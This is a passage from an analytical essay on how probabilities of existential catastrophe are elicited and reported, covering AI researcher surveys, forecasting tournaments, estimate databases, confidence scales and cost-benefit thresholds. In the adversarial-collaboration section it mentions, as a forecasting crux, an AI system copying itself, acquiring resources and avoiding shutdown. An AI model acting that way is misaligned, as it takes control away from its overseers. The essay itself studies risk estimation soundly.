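| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

Respondents to the extinction question estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". High-level machine intelligence means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

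For the last two surveys, AI Impacts wrote to every researcher it could reach who had recently published at one of six leading venues. This is much better than surveying a conference audience, but most of the researchers did not reply. In the latest survey, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered some version of the extinction question gave a probability of at least 10%. That is about 760 people, or 4% of the 19,874 it invited. The result describes the field only if those who did not reply would have answered much like those who did.

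Critics of the 2023 survey, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* and elsewhere, said it overstated the danger. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers the main complaints about its method. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so few people could have accepted or declined because of the questions about extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of very capable AI gave the same median estimate as everyone else, 5%.

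This is good evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the 5% figure. It is weaker evidence against bias from the absence of people who refused because they thought the exercise was pointless. AI Impacts knows of a few such people, and a tiny informal poll suggested that they might make up a tenth of non-respondents, though AI Impacts considers this unlikely. Suppose that the poll was right, that all of these people would have answered zero, and that the other non-respondents resembled the respondents. The true median would then be the answer at about the 45th percentile of the actual replies, which in 2023 was still 5%.

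The 10% median from the latest survey is less secure. Since 49% of the answers were below 10%, the same assumption would push the median below 10%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few have changed their minds. The doubling of the median therefore exaggerates how far opinion moved, as the mean for the general question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

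Neither average describes a consensus. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the 25th and 75th percentiles of the December 2024 answers as 1% and 25%.

It is also unclear which way the choice of venues biases the results. The latest survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the six venues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods, suggests that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. These researchers might expect AI to advance faster but also to do less harm.

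### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts randomly gives each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. In 2023, the median answer was 5% for the general version and for a version limited to the next hundred years, but 10% for a version about "human inability to control" advanced AI. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more likely to do so than AI in general. Respondents probably gave higher answers because naming a mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine.

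Wording has a much larger effect on the dates. High-level machine intelligence means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the latest survey, the median year for this was 2042, but the median year by which every occupation could be automated was 2098. The two dates should be close, because machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. The 56-year gap is much larger than the change between surveys, which was five years from 2023 to 2024. Because AI Impacts asks nearly the same questions each time, its surveys are better evidence about whether opinion is changing than about when the technology will arrive.

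The answer format can matter even more. In a survey discussed in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute, which studies forecasting methods, asked members of the public how likely extinction was. Their estimates were about a million times lower when they gave odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. The odds version apparently included examples of very unlikely events, which may have lowered the estimates. But the percentage version may have raised estimates, since people mostly use percentages for events with at least a 1% chance.

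An institute employee expected the effect to be smaller among experts, who have often settled on a number already, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still multiply an estimate by 1,000.

AI Impacts itself says there is little reason to think its respondents' forecasts are highly reliable. It defends the survey partly on the grounds that people used to claim nobody working in AI worried about extinction. The survey is well suited to testing that claim, because several hundred worried researchers refute it whatever the others think. But the survey does not provide the accurate probability that a cost-benefit analysis needs.

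### Medians do not multiply

An analyst may want to combine survey answers by multiplying the median probability that people will build superintelligent AI by the median probability that it would then cause extinction. Beard and colleagues warn that the product can be very different from the group's median probability that both will happen.

Suppose that three experts estimate the probability of A, and the probability of B if A happens:

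| | P(A) | P(B given A) | P(A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Second expert | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Third expert | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

Multiplying the two medians gives 0.25, nearly three times the median of the experts' own products. Multiplying the means also gives 0.25, since the mean of each column of inputs is 0.5, but the mean of the products is about 0.14. The results differ because the experts who think A likely think B unlikely, which a published table of averages does not show.

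Median estimates for separate causes do not add up to the median for the total risk either. If three people each give a 1% chance of extinction from a different cause and zero from the other two, the median for each cause is zero while the median for the total is 1%. Survey organisers can avoid both problems by asking for the overall probability as well as its parts, and by publishing each respondent's answers together.

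The median is also not always the best summary for the purpose. Beard and colleagues cite Alexey Turchin, who writes on global risks, as arguing that people planning for AI safety should look at the earliest date by which very capable AI could arrive. Someone who prepares only for the median date will be too late half the time.

### Delphi, IDEA and performance weighting

Respondents to an ordinary survey don't find out what they have overlooked. The Delphi technique, which RAND developed in the 1950s, corrects this by letting experts read one another's anonymous reasons and then revise their estimates. A facilitator summarises each round, and experts whose answers are far from the others' have to justify them.

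The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) puts less emphasis on consensus. Experts discuss their differences and defend their estimates to each other. Each then submits a final estimate anonymously, and the organiser combines the estimates.

Roger Cooke's method instead has each expert answer test questions with ranges. A well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges should contain the right answer to about 18 questions out of 20, so an expert who manages only nine is badly overconfident. The method gives most weight to experts whose ranges are both reliable and narrow, and may give none to the rest.

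Analysts have no test questions about extinction, so they have tried other ways of deciding how much weight to give each expert. Some ask experts to rate one another, which may measure reputation more than accuracy. Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall asked experts the same questions about sea level rise two years apart to see whose answers were stable. But as Beard and colleagues observe, an answer may change either because the expert was guessing or because the expert learned something.

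Beard and colleagues wanted researchers to make much more use of Delphi and IDEA, because both methods can bring in several disciplines, make participants give reasons and let them change their minds. They said this would benefit any update of Pamlin and Armstrong's report for the Global Challenges Foundation, which had no transparent method for reaching its probabilities, and the study of AI risk, where nearly all the estimates came from simple surveys.

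An unpublished study by David Manheim shows what careful questioning can add. He asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people, and many refused to accept that it could happen. Manheim pointed out that other natural events could be catastrophic, and asked for a fundamental reason why disease was different. He then had them work out what properties such a disease would need. In the end only one expert still called it impossible, now on the grounds that public health measures would always be enough to stop it.

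That reason is more useful than the original refusal, because other people can test it. But an interviewer who argues with experts until they accept a possibility may also influence the probability they give. In group discussions, participants may move towards the majority to avoid an argument, or split into camps and become more extreme. Discussion also cannot correct for an unrepresentative panel.

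### A Delphi study of AI risks

The largest recent attempt to apply Delphi to AI is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A panel of 272 experts rated 24 risks, from discrimination to cyberattacks, over three rounds in late 2025. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

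The study's threshold for catastrophe is far below an existential catastrophe. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A single severe hurricane can cause $100 billion in damage. The study therefore does not fill the gap that Beard and colleagues identified.

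Its 18 figures are also hard to combine because the categories overlap. If the risks were independent, a 10% chance of each would mean an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years, but a single event could count under two categories, as when "dangerous capabilities" cause harm through "weapons and cyberattacks". The ratings are more useful for deciding where to act. The experts thought that cost-effective precautions would reduce every risk, but that five would remain above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

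### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasting tournaments give people a stronger reason to think carefully, because the organisers score their answers and often pay the winners. Scoring is difficult to arrange for questions about extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that tournaments suit the subject badly, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term indicators are hard to find. Tetlock led the project that identified the first superforecasters, whose accuracy fell considerably on questions about events more than a year ahead.

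Prediction markets have a similar problem, since nobody could collect the winnings from a bet on extinction. The forecasting site Metaculus opened a question on human extinction but had to ask users to answer it "in good faith". One proposal is to trade something that would be valuable in a disaster, such as places in a shelter. Another is to bet on related events that people would survive, such as a large asteroid passing closer than the Moon.

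The Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger and Tetlock both work, tried a different solution in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it had 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. They went through four stages:

- each person made forecasts alone;
- superforecasters and experts discussed the questions in separate teams;
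- mixed teams of superforecasters and experts tried to persuade each other;
- participants read another team's arguments and made their final forecasts.

The institute rewarded accuracy on questions that would be answered in the near future. For questions that it could not resolve, participants also had to predict what other participants would say. It gave bonuses to participants who made these predictions accurately and whose written reasons were persuasive.

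Forecasters can be scored on how well they predict other people's forecasts, because someone who can predict how thoughtful people will respond to the evidence probably understands the evidence. This gives participants a reason to work on questions about 2100, but it rewards agreement with the group's view even if that view is wrong. The best predictors of other people's views gave lower estimates of every catastrophic and extinction risk. This might mean that better judges think the risks are lower, or only that people with moderate views find other people easier to predict.

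The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The main medians for the period to 2100 were:

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The institute reported that, in percentage points, the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. As ratios, the gaps for extinction are almost the same, with the experts' estimate about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from a general attitude to unprecedented disasters rather than from beliefs about AI.

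The superforecasters also ranked the hazards differently from Toby Ord. They put the probability of extinction from engineered pathogens at 0.01%, about a seventh of their figure for nuclear war. Ord estimated that an existential catastrophe was about 33 times as likely from an engineered pandemic as from nuclear war. His definition of existential catastrophe includes permanent collapse, but this probably does not explain the difference, because collapse without extinction seems at least as likely after a nuclear war as after a pandemic.

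### Who took part, and why few changed their minds

The experts were not a representative sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long taken existential risk seriously. One commenter on the institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. He or she suggested that experts who commit months to such an unusual project may be more open than their colleagues to unusual conclusions, which would make their estimates higher than is typical in their fields.

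The published 95% confidence intervals show only how much the median might vary if the institute recruited more people of the same kind. They do not reflect the possibility that such people are wrong, or how uncertain each of them felt. For total extinction risk, the top of the superforecasters' interval is only twice the bottom, but the estimate may be less precise than that narrow range suggests.

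Few participants changed their minds, although the institute paid for persuasion. This may partly reflect how the discussion worked. Former participants said that replies could take more than a week, notes were often hasty and hard to follow, and they barely knew their mostly anonymous teammates. One wanted to arrange calls to explore disagreements properly.

### Checking the short-term forecasts

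By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. It published the results that September. The most striking errors described in its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* concern AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
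| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. If each group were one forecaster and the four outcomes were independent, the outcomes would shift the odds in the experts' favour by a factor of about 65. But all four reflect the same rapid progress in language models. If they count as only one piece of evidence, the factor is about 3.

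The superforecasters were closer on climate technology, though both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Perhaps the experts expected all technology to advance faster, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

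Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. On these questions, the median of many participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts.

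But individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Even the pooled forecasts did not beat the second assumption. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favors both assumptions. Assuming that nothing will change is especially unhelpful for existential risk, because that forecast would be right every time until the catastrophe happened.

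The institute also tested whether the more accurate participants had different views about risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the results do not support trusting either the high or the low estimates on the basis of forecasters' accuracy. Skill may still matter, because 38 questions, some of them closely related, measure it only roughly, and the test could easily have missed a weak relationship.

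### Bringing opponents together

The institute also tested whether closer discussion would help. In a study published in 2024, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI and had them work together to find out why, an exercise called an adversarial collaboration. The concerned group, all experts, gave a median 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

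Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants then looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would be expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

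The groups were much closer on whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics gave this a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. Lengthening the period and lowering the severity threshold reduced the disagreement from a factor of about 170 to 1.3. Many of the sceptics apparently thought that AI could eventually do severe harm, but doubted that it would cause an existential catastrophe this century.

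The institute has continued to collect forecasts about AI from experts, experienced forecasters and the public. In late spring 2026, it asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that would kill at least 10% of people. Bloomberg, in an article republished in Greek by Insider.gr, called the institute's surveys the best attempt it knew of to predict such things. It said AI will "probably not" kill everyone, but that the chances were still worryingly high. The survey question, however, was about catastrophe, not extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median probability of extinction from any cause was less than a third of their median for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was a ninth of theirs.

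### How many cases it would take

Tournaments could include more questions and run for longer, but forecasts of rare events would still be hard to score. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of independent events a 1% chance, and another gives each a 0.1% chance. Each time an event fails to happen, the odds shift towards the second forecaster by a factor of 0.999 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.009. Starting from even odds, it takes about 500 cases without a single event to reach 100 to 1 in the second forecaster's favour. If one event happens, the odds shift back by a factor of 10, which cancels about 250 of those cases.

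The tournament's two figures for AI extinction, 0.38% and 3%, are a little easier to test against each other. It would still take about 170 independent cases without an extinction to favour the lower figure by 100 to 1, and humanity provides only one case.

Organisers could collect hundreds of less drastic events, such as coups or industrial accidents, and check whether those that forecasters give a 1% chance happen about one time in 100. This would at least identify forecasters who habitually say 1% when they should say 0.01%. An institute employee said in the discussion of the tournament that very little research had examined forecasters' accuracy at low probabilities and that the institute had started a project on it.

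The next large group of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has said so, the odds will shift towards the experts by a factor of nine, and if not, they will shift towards the superforecasters by a factor of less than 1.1.

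## How estimates are reported and repeated

A published probability soon reaches people who have not seen how its author arrived at it. Beard and colleagues think this helps unreliable figures spread. They claim that existential risk researchers frequently rely on poorly made estimates when better ones exist, and repeat "bad, or even discredited, science" in academic papers as well as in public.

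To prove that poor estimates are repeated in place of better ones, a critic would have to show that an estimate was poor, that a better one for the same event already existed, and that people often cited the poor one anyway. Beard and colleagues give plenty of evidence that many estimates are poor, but much less about who cites them. They write that bad examples persist in research on pandemics, space weather and nuclear war, where they also find some of the best work, but they do not identify those examples or count citations.

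The charge is still believable. People quote Stern's extinction rate as a forecast, and Hellman reduced his own wide range for nuclear war to a single round number. But a few cases cannot show that the practice is common. Counting citations without reading them would not show this either, because some authors cite a weak estimate to criticise it.

### Placeholder figures from 2015

Later collections copied the figures in the Global Challenges Foundation's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015), by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong. Pamlin and Armstrong called their probabilities "placeholder estimates" and planned to improve them with expert elicitation, fault trees and simulations. They published the numbers anyway because they thought a lack of numbers might partly explain why so few people took an interest in such risks.

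They said openly that some of the figures came from rigorous calculations, as with asteroids, and others were "guesstimates by interested experts", as with AI. They also rated each risk on three scales: how well people understand the sequence of events that would lead to the worst outcome, how much of the necessary data exists, and what kind of estimate is available. However, they added that organisations should begin to include the estimates in strategic assessments, which is a demanding use for placeholder figures.

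Rowe and Beard say that Pamlin and Armstrong took their figures for nuclear war (5% for an impact that could start a collapse, 0.005% for permanent collapse or extinction) from the risk-analysis websites of Metabiota and InSTEDD. A website address does not show readers how the figures were calculated. The reference may also belong to another entry, since both organisations are known mainly for work on disease outbreaks.

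Better-documented work already existed. Hellman had published his chain of four numbers in 2008, and Barrett, Baum and Hostetler had published their fault tree in 2013. Pamlin and Armstrong thank Hellman and credit Baum with helping to develop their method of choosing risks. If the annual risk is constant, the fault tree's two medians, 0.3% and 0.9% a year, come to about 26% and 60% a century for one type of nuclear war alone. Not every such war would be severe enough to start a collapse, and 5% lies within Hellman's range of 2% to 39%. The 5% figure may therefore be defensible, but its readers had no way to judge whether it was.

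The second figure, which matters more for existential risk, implies that one such war in 1,000 would lead to permanent collapse or extinction. Toby Ord also starts from a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war in the next century, as Aird records, but he thinks one in 50 such wars would end humanity's potential. His total is therefore 0.1%, 20 times higher.

Rowe and Beard report that the only source for unknown risks was Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 survey of conference participants. That survey gives an indirect estimate at best. Its median for all causes was 19%, and the medians for its eight named causes add up to about 17.6%. The difference of 1.4 percentage points is not a valid estimate of the risk from everything else, because medians cannot be combined in this way.

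The press made the report sound more authoritative than it was. International Business Times announced that Oxford University scientists had "established" the twelve greatest threats to civilisation, with climate change and nuclear war "topping the list". Only one of the two main authors worked at Oxford, and the order of the list follows the report's four categories of risk rather than any ranking.

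### Decker's eruption rate

Robert Decker's estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt comes from a 1990 paper, "How often does a Minoan eruption occur?" The title refers to the Bronze Age eruption of Thera, now Santorini, which was far smaller than a supervolcanic eruption. Judging by the title, existential risk researchers took their rate from a paper mainly about smaller eruptions.

Beard and colleagues come closest to documenting their charge here, by naming an estimate that researchers in the field cite widely but many volcanologists consider pessimistic. Their review also lists sources from 2008 and 2011 that a writer could have consulted on large eruptions.

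An estimate that is higher than most others can still be right. Beard and colleagues call the analysis of the geological record speculative, and erosion can remove the traces of old eruptions, which would make a simple count too low. A writer can avoid the mistake of citing Decker alone by giving the range of published rates.

The choice of eruption rate may also matter less than it seems. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from a supervolcano at 1 in 10,000 over the next hundred years, while Pamlin and Armstrong put it at about 1 in 3.3 million. These estimates differ by a factor of more than 300, and only an enormous disagreement about how often volcanoes erupt could explain that. Most of the gap probably reflects different views about whether humanity would recover.

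### The database

Aird built his public database of existential risk estimates as a spreadsheet that anyone could comment on. It records who made each estimate and when, what they were estimating, the figure, the source and any notes. Aird also states whether he had properly read the source. In the May 2020 version, he had not done so for 7 of the 12 entries on total risk.

The database corrects some earlier problems. Aird left out Stern's figure because Stern had not meant it as an estimate. He also noticed that Beard and colleagues' appendix gives no time frame for the 2008 survey's predictions, and he thinks this omission is a mistake because the survey asked about the period to 2100.

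Copying estimates into Aird's database introduced new mistakes. The database gives Pamlin and Armstrong's figures for ecological catastrophe and for uncertain risks as 0.5% each and labels both as the chance of permanent collapse or extinction, but in the executive summary of their report, 0.5% appears only on the chart for the lower threshold. The climate figure covers 200 years in the summary but 100 in the database. Aird notes that he had not properly read the source for these entries, but someone who copies only the number will not pass on that warning.

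Even correct entries are easy to misread because a single column lists figures that measure different things. The nuclear entries include one from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and one from David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a global disaster.

| Source of the estimate | Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Pamlin and Armstrong | Permanent collapse or extinction within 100 years | 0.005% |
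| Ord | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 0.1% |
| Denkenberger | Loss of humanity's long-term potential per year | 0.29% |
| 80,000 Hours | Civilisation-ending nuclear war in the next century | at least 0.3% |
| 2008 conference survey | Human extinction by 2100 | 1% |

Denkenberger's estimate is almost the same number as 80,000 Hours' minimum for a century, but his covers a single year. At a constant rate, it comes to about 25% over a century, more than 80 times that minimum. Aird warns that most estimates within each category are not of exactly the same thing.

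The database nonetheless averages eight estimates of total risk, after converting each to a chance per century. The mean is 18.2% and the median 17.6%. The eight include Ord's figure for existential catastrophe, several for extinction, and Rees's even odds that our present civilisation will not survive. The mean is therefore not the probability of any particular event. Leaving out Rees's estimate lowers it to 13.5%.

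Each of these estimates also has a "subjective quality weighting". The 2008 survey gets 10, a forecast from the website Metaculus gets 3, and the others get 1 each. The survey pools many people's views, but they were a conference audience and the organisers urged caution, so a weight ten times that of Ord's book seems generous. The printed averages don't use these weights. Applying the weights would lower the mean only slightly, to 17.5%, but the survey would then have more than half of the total weight.

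### Counting the same evidence twice

Aird warns against treating similar figures from several people as independent support, because many of the estimators had probably seen or discussed each other's figures. Sandberg, Bostrom, Armstrong and Ord all worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Pamlin and Armstrong thank the other three for their help. Ord's table has since become an anchor for other people's estimates.

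Researchers reuse the inputs to earlier estimates as well as the conclusions. Denkenberger took his annual probability of nuclear war from Barrett and colleagues, who had taken their frequency of crises from Hellman. He combined it with a survey about the effects of nuclear war that he sent to 31 researchers. Seven people answered, including himself. Sandberg then adapted the model and got a loss of 0.051% a year, about a sixth of Denkenberger's. The database lists these as two estimates, but the second is better evidence of the model's sensitivity than of the size of the risk.

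A list of estimates could reduce the problem by recording the source of each estimate's main inputs. If three figures for nuclear war all depend on the same count of crises, a correction to that count should change all three, and readers should treat their agreement on it as one piece of evidence.

### Why qualifications disappear

Rowe and Beard recommend that authors state the purpose of every probability they publish and explain how they reached it, especially which considerations influenced them most. Beard and colleagues accept that researchers may need to simplify when communicating with the public, but say they should still give each other clear statements of method and uncertainty.

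These rules are sensible, but following them doesn't ensure that the information is passed on. Pamlin and Armstrong followed the first one. They said what their numbers were for, called them placeholders and rated the evidence. The database entries include none of this. A stated purpose helps only if people who repeat the estimate include it, so lists of estimates need a column for purpose.

When authors hide their uncertainty and reasoning, Beard and colleagues blame concern for reputation, but they do not accept it as an excuse. The infectious disease experts in David Manheim's study refused to let him quote them because they thought even discussing an extreme pandemic could damage their reputations. Their refusal is direct evidence of that concern, but they were worried about discussing the subject at all, not about admitting uncertainty.

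Beard and colleagues suspect that people respond at least as well to an overconfident survey of a few experts as to a careful one that reports its uncertainty. They also think it is often easier to get people to accept one well-known person's judgement than a collective judgement that includes it. If so, single numbers from well-known people will spread most easily.

An estimate can still spread when the person who made it admits it is unreliable. The AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%. He called this "kind of a random number" and said he would give different numbers if asked again. The database still includes the 10% figure, with his warning in the notes.

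### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses one set of terms for how probable something is and another for how well the evidence supports that judgement. Rowe and Beard give its likelihood scale:

| Probability | Term |
|---|---|
| At least 99% | Virtually certain |
| At least 90% | Very likely |
| At least 66% | Likely |
| Between 33% and 66% | About as likely as not |
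| At most 33% | Unlikely |
| At most 10% | Very unlikely |
| At most 1% | Exceptionally unlikely |

Confidence has five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. The level depends on the quality and amount of the evidence and on how much experts agree about it. For example, the Panel wrote in 2013, with medium confidence, that 1983–2012 was "likely" the warmest 30-year period of the last 1,400 years in the Northern Hemisphere.

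A confidence level indicates how easily new evidence could change a probability. Two estimates can have the same probability but different confidence levels. Someone might give an ordinary coin a 50% chance of landing heads and one of two unknown boxers a 50% chance of winning. Another look at the coin would change the first estimate little, but a single fact about the boxers could move the second to 90%.

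Pamlin and Armstrong's estimate for nuclear war might read as follows in this form:

*Within the next 100 years, nuclear war is very unlikely to cause an impact that could start a collapse, and exceptionally unlikely to lead to permanent collapse or extinction (very low confidence).*

The rewritten version makes the weakness of the evidence obvious, but it loses too much information. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers everything from zero to 1%, and 1% is 200 times the original 0.005%. Most published figures for individual hazards would fall into the same band, so a reader could not tell a risk of 1 in 200 from one of 1 in a million. The scale would need more terms at the bottom, perhaps one for each factor of ten. A simpler solution is to keep the number and add the confidence level, as in "0.005%, very low confidence". This is close to the proposal by Rowe and Beard, who want confidence reported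 alongside the probability rather than in place of it.

Rowe and Beard hope that low confidence ratings would encourage experts to seek more agreement. But in a small field, people can agree because they have read the same few estimates, and such agreement should not raise confidence. An assessor would have to ask whether the experts reached their views independently.

### A hierarchy of evidence

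Rowe and Beard sketch a ranking of methods for estimating probabilities, similar to medical researchers' rankings of evidence. It runs from the methods that give the least arbitrary figures to those that give the most arbitrary. Frequencies of past events come first, followed by judgements that use substantial evidence and a clear method, such as a Delphi study. Simple averages of expert opinion come next, then one expert's estimate, and finally an intuitive guess.

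The lower part of this order seems right as a default. The top is more doubtful, because a frequency can come from the wrong record. Suppose a town has had no serious flood in 50 years. By the 3/n rule, the annual risk is probably below 6%. But builders finished a dam upstream two years ago, and a panel of engineers who inspected it and compared their reasons now puts the chance of collapse this year at 20%. Although the frequency involves less personal judgement, the engineers' estimate deserves more weight because nearly all of the flood record comes from before the dam was finished.

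Rowe and Beard say that people consider the choice of a sample less open to bias than an expert's opinion, but their own examples suggest that this choice can be biased too. Hellman chose which crises to count with the aim of seeming moderate, and the rate of laboratory infections depends heavily on which record an analyst uses and whether it counts laboratories or workers. Rowe and Beard also warn that past frequencies may mislead for hazards that people create, so they presumably allow exceptions to ranking samples above expert opinion.

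Reviewers in medicine lower the rank of a trial if its organisers ran it badly or studied the wrong kind of patient. An evaluator of existential risk could likewise first check whether the evidence concerns the right event under present conditions, then use the hierarchy only to choose between estimates that pass.

A single rank would still hide a lot, because most estimates combine several kinds of evidence. For asteroids, Pamlin and Armstrong gave a 0.01% chance of a major impact and a 0.00013% chance of permanent collapse or extinction, so they assumed that about one in 77 such impacts would have the worst outcome. Astronomers can support the first number with observations, but nobody has a record of how civilisations recover from such impacts. An evaluator should rank the chance of an impact and the assumption about its outcome separately, or give the whole estimate the lower rank.

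### Practice since 2020

Some later work meets these standards better. Carlsmith published a probability for each step of his argument, along with reviews by people who disagreed with him. The Forecasting Research Institute defined its thresholds, reported the spread of its forecasts and scored those it could. *Extinction of the human species*, a later review of possible causes, gives experts' probabilities where available and acknowledges "deep uncertainty and methodological challenges". In a 2024 introduction to their reprinted article, Beard and colleagues wrote that its recommendations continued to inform the field, though they were assessing their own work.

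The signs are mixed on whether people have become more careful about repeating estimates. The reprint has its own broken reference, because the note for Pamlin and Armstrong's report leads to a paper on biological engineering. In 2026, Bloomberg used a survey about catastrophe to discuss extinction.

A proper test would take pairs of estimates for the same hazard and threshold, one well made and one poorly made, and count how often researchers cited each before and after 2020. It would also record whether the citing researchers included the period, the threshold and the author's warnings. Supervolcanoes would be a good place to start, since alternatives to Decker's rate have already been published.

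## Whether the probabilities should guide policy

### When a number can change a decision

An estimate that is too rough for prediction can still be good enough for making a decision. In GCRI's summary of his reply to Beard and colleagues, Seth Baum argues that quantifying a risk is important only when the result affects what people do. If an action reduces a risk and has no downside, people should take it whatever the size of the risk. *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum 2019) gives the example of switching off the light when leaving a room, which saves money and very slightly reduces the risk from global warming. People can decide to do this without a climate model.

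Most policies have a cost, so the size of the risk usually matters. Suppose that a measure costs C and would reduce the probability of a catastrophe, p, by a proportion r, and that the catastrophe would cause a loss L. The expected loss is pL without the measure and (1 − r)pL with it. The measure is worth its cost if the difference, rpL, is greater than C. The break-even probability is therefore:

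p* = C ÷ (rL)

For example, a $10 billion programme might reduce the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe by 1%. The programme breaks even if the probability of the catastrophe is $10 billion ÷ (0.01 × $100 trillion), or 1%. If the published estimates run from 2% to 30%, the programme is worthwhile at every estimate, so narrowing the range would not change the decision.

If the estimates run from 0.1% to 3%, the decision depends on how an official weighs them. An official who gives equal weight to every probability in the range gets an average of 1.55%, which supports the programme, but one who spreads the weight evenly on a logarithmic scale gets 0.85%, which does not support it. Better evidence would be valuable because it could change the decision.

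### What the formula leaves out

Many measures have benefits besides preventing the catastrophe, and an analyst can subtract these from C. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, gives a pandemic example. COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, so lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would justify spending up to $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley expect the measures they recommend to cost less than this. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so the measures would need to prevent only one in five to achieve that reduction. If they can, the programme is worth its cost even if the chance of an existential pandemic is zero.

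Decisions are harder when a measure reduces one catastrophic risk but increases another. Baum's examples include nuclear power, which can limit global warming but can also help more countries build nuclear weapons. Nuclear disarmament poses a similar problem, because nuclear weapons may make major wars less likely but deadlier. If they make such wars a quarter as likely, they reduce expected deaths only if they make each war less than four times as deadly. A government would need estimates of both ratios, which a survey that reports the probability of nuclear war does not provide.

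The effect of a measure, r, is often as uncertain as the risk itself, p. If r and p are unrelated, an analyst can multiply their averages. But they may well be related, since a danger that is hard to control is both more likely to cause a catastrophe and harder to reduce. Suppose there is an equal chance that p is 10% and r is 0.1%, or that p is 0.1% and r is 10%. Each averages 5.05%, and multiplying the averages gives a benefit of $255 billion from preventing a $100 trillion loss, but the true benefit is $10 billion in both cases.

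The loss, L, can matter more than either. A hundred trillion dollars is roughly one year of the world's economic output, which is a low estimate of the loss from human extinction. American regulators value a life saved at $7 million or more. At $7 million each, the deaths of 330 million Americans alone would be a loss of $2,310 trillion, and the break-even probability for the $10 billion programme would fall from 1% to about 0.04%.

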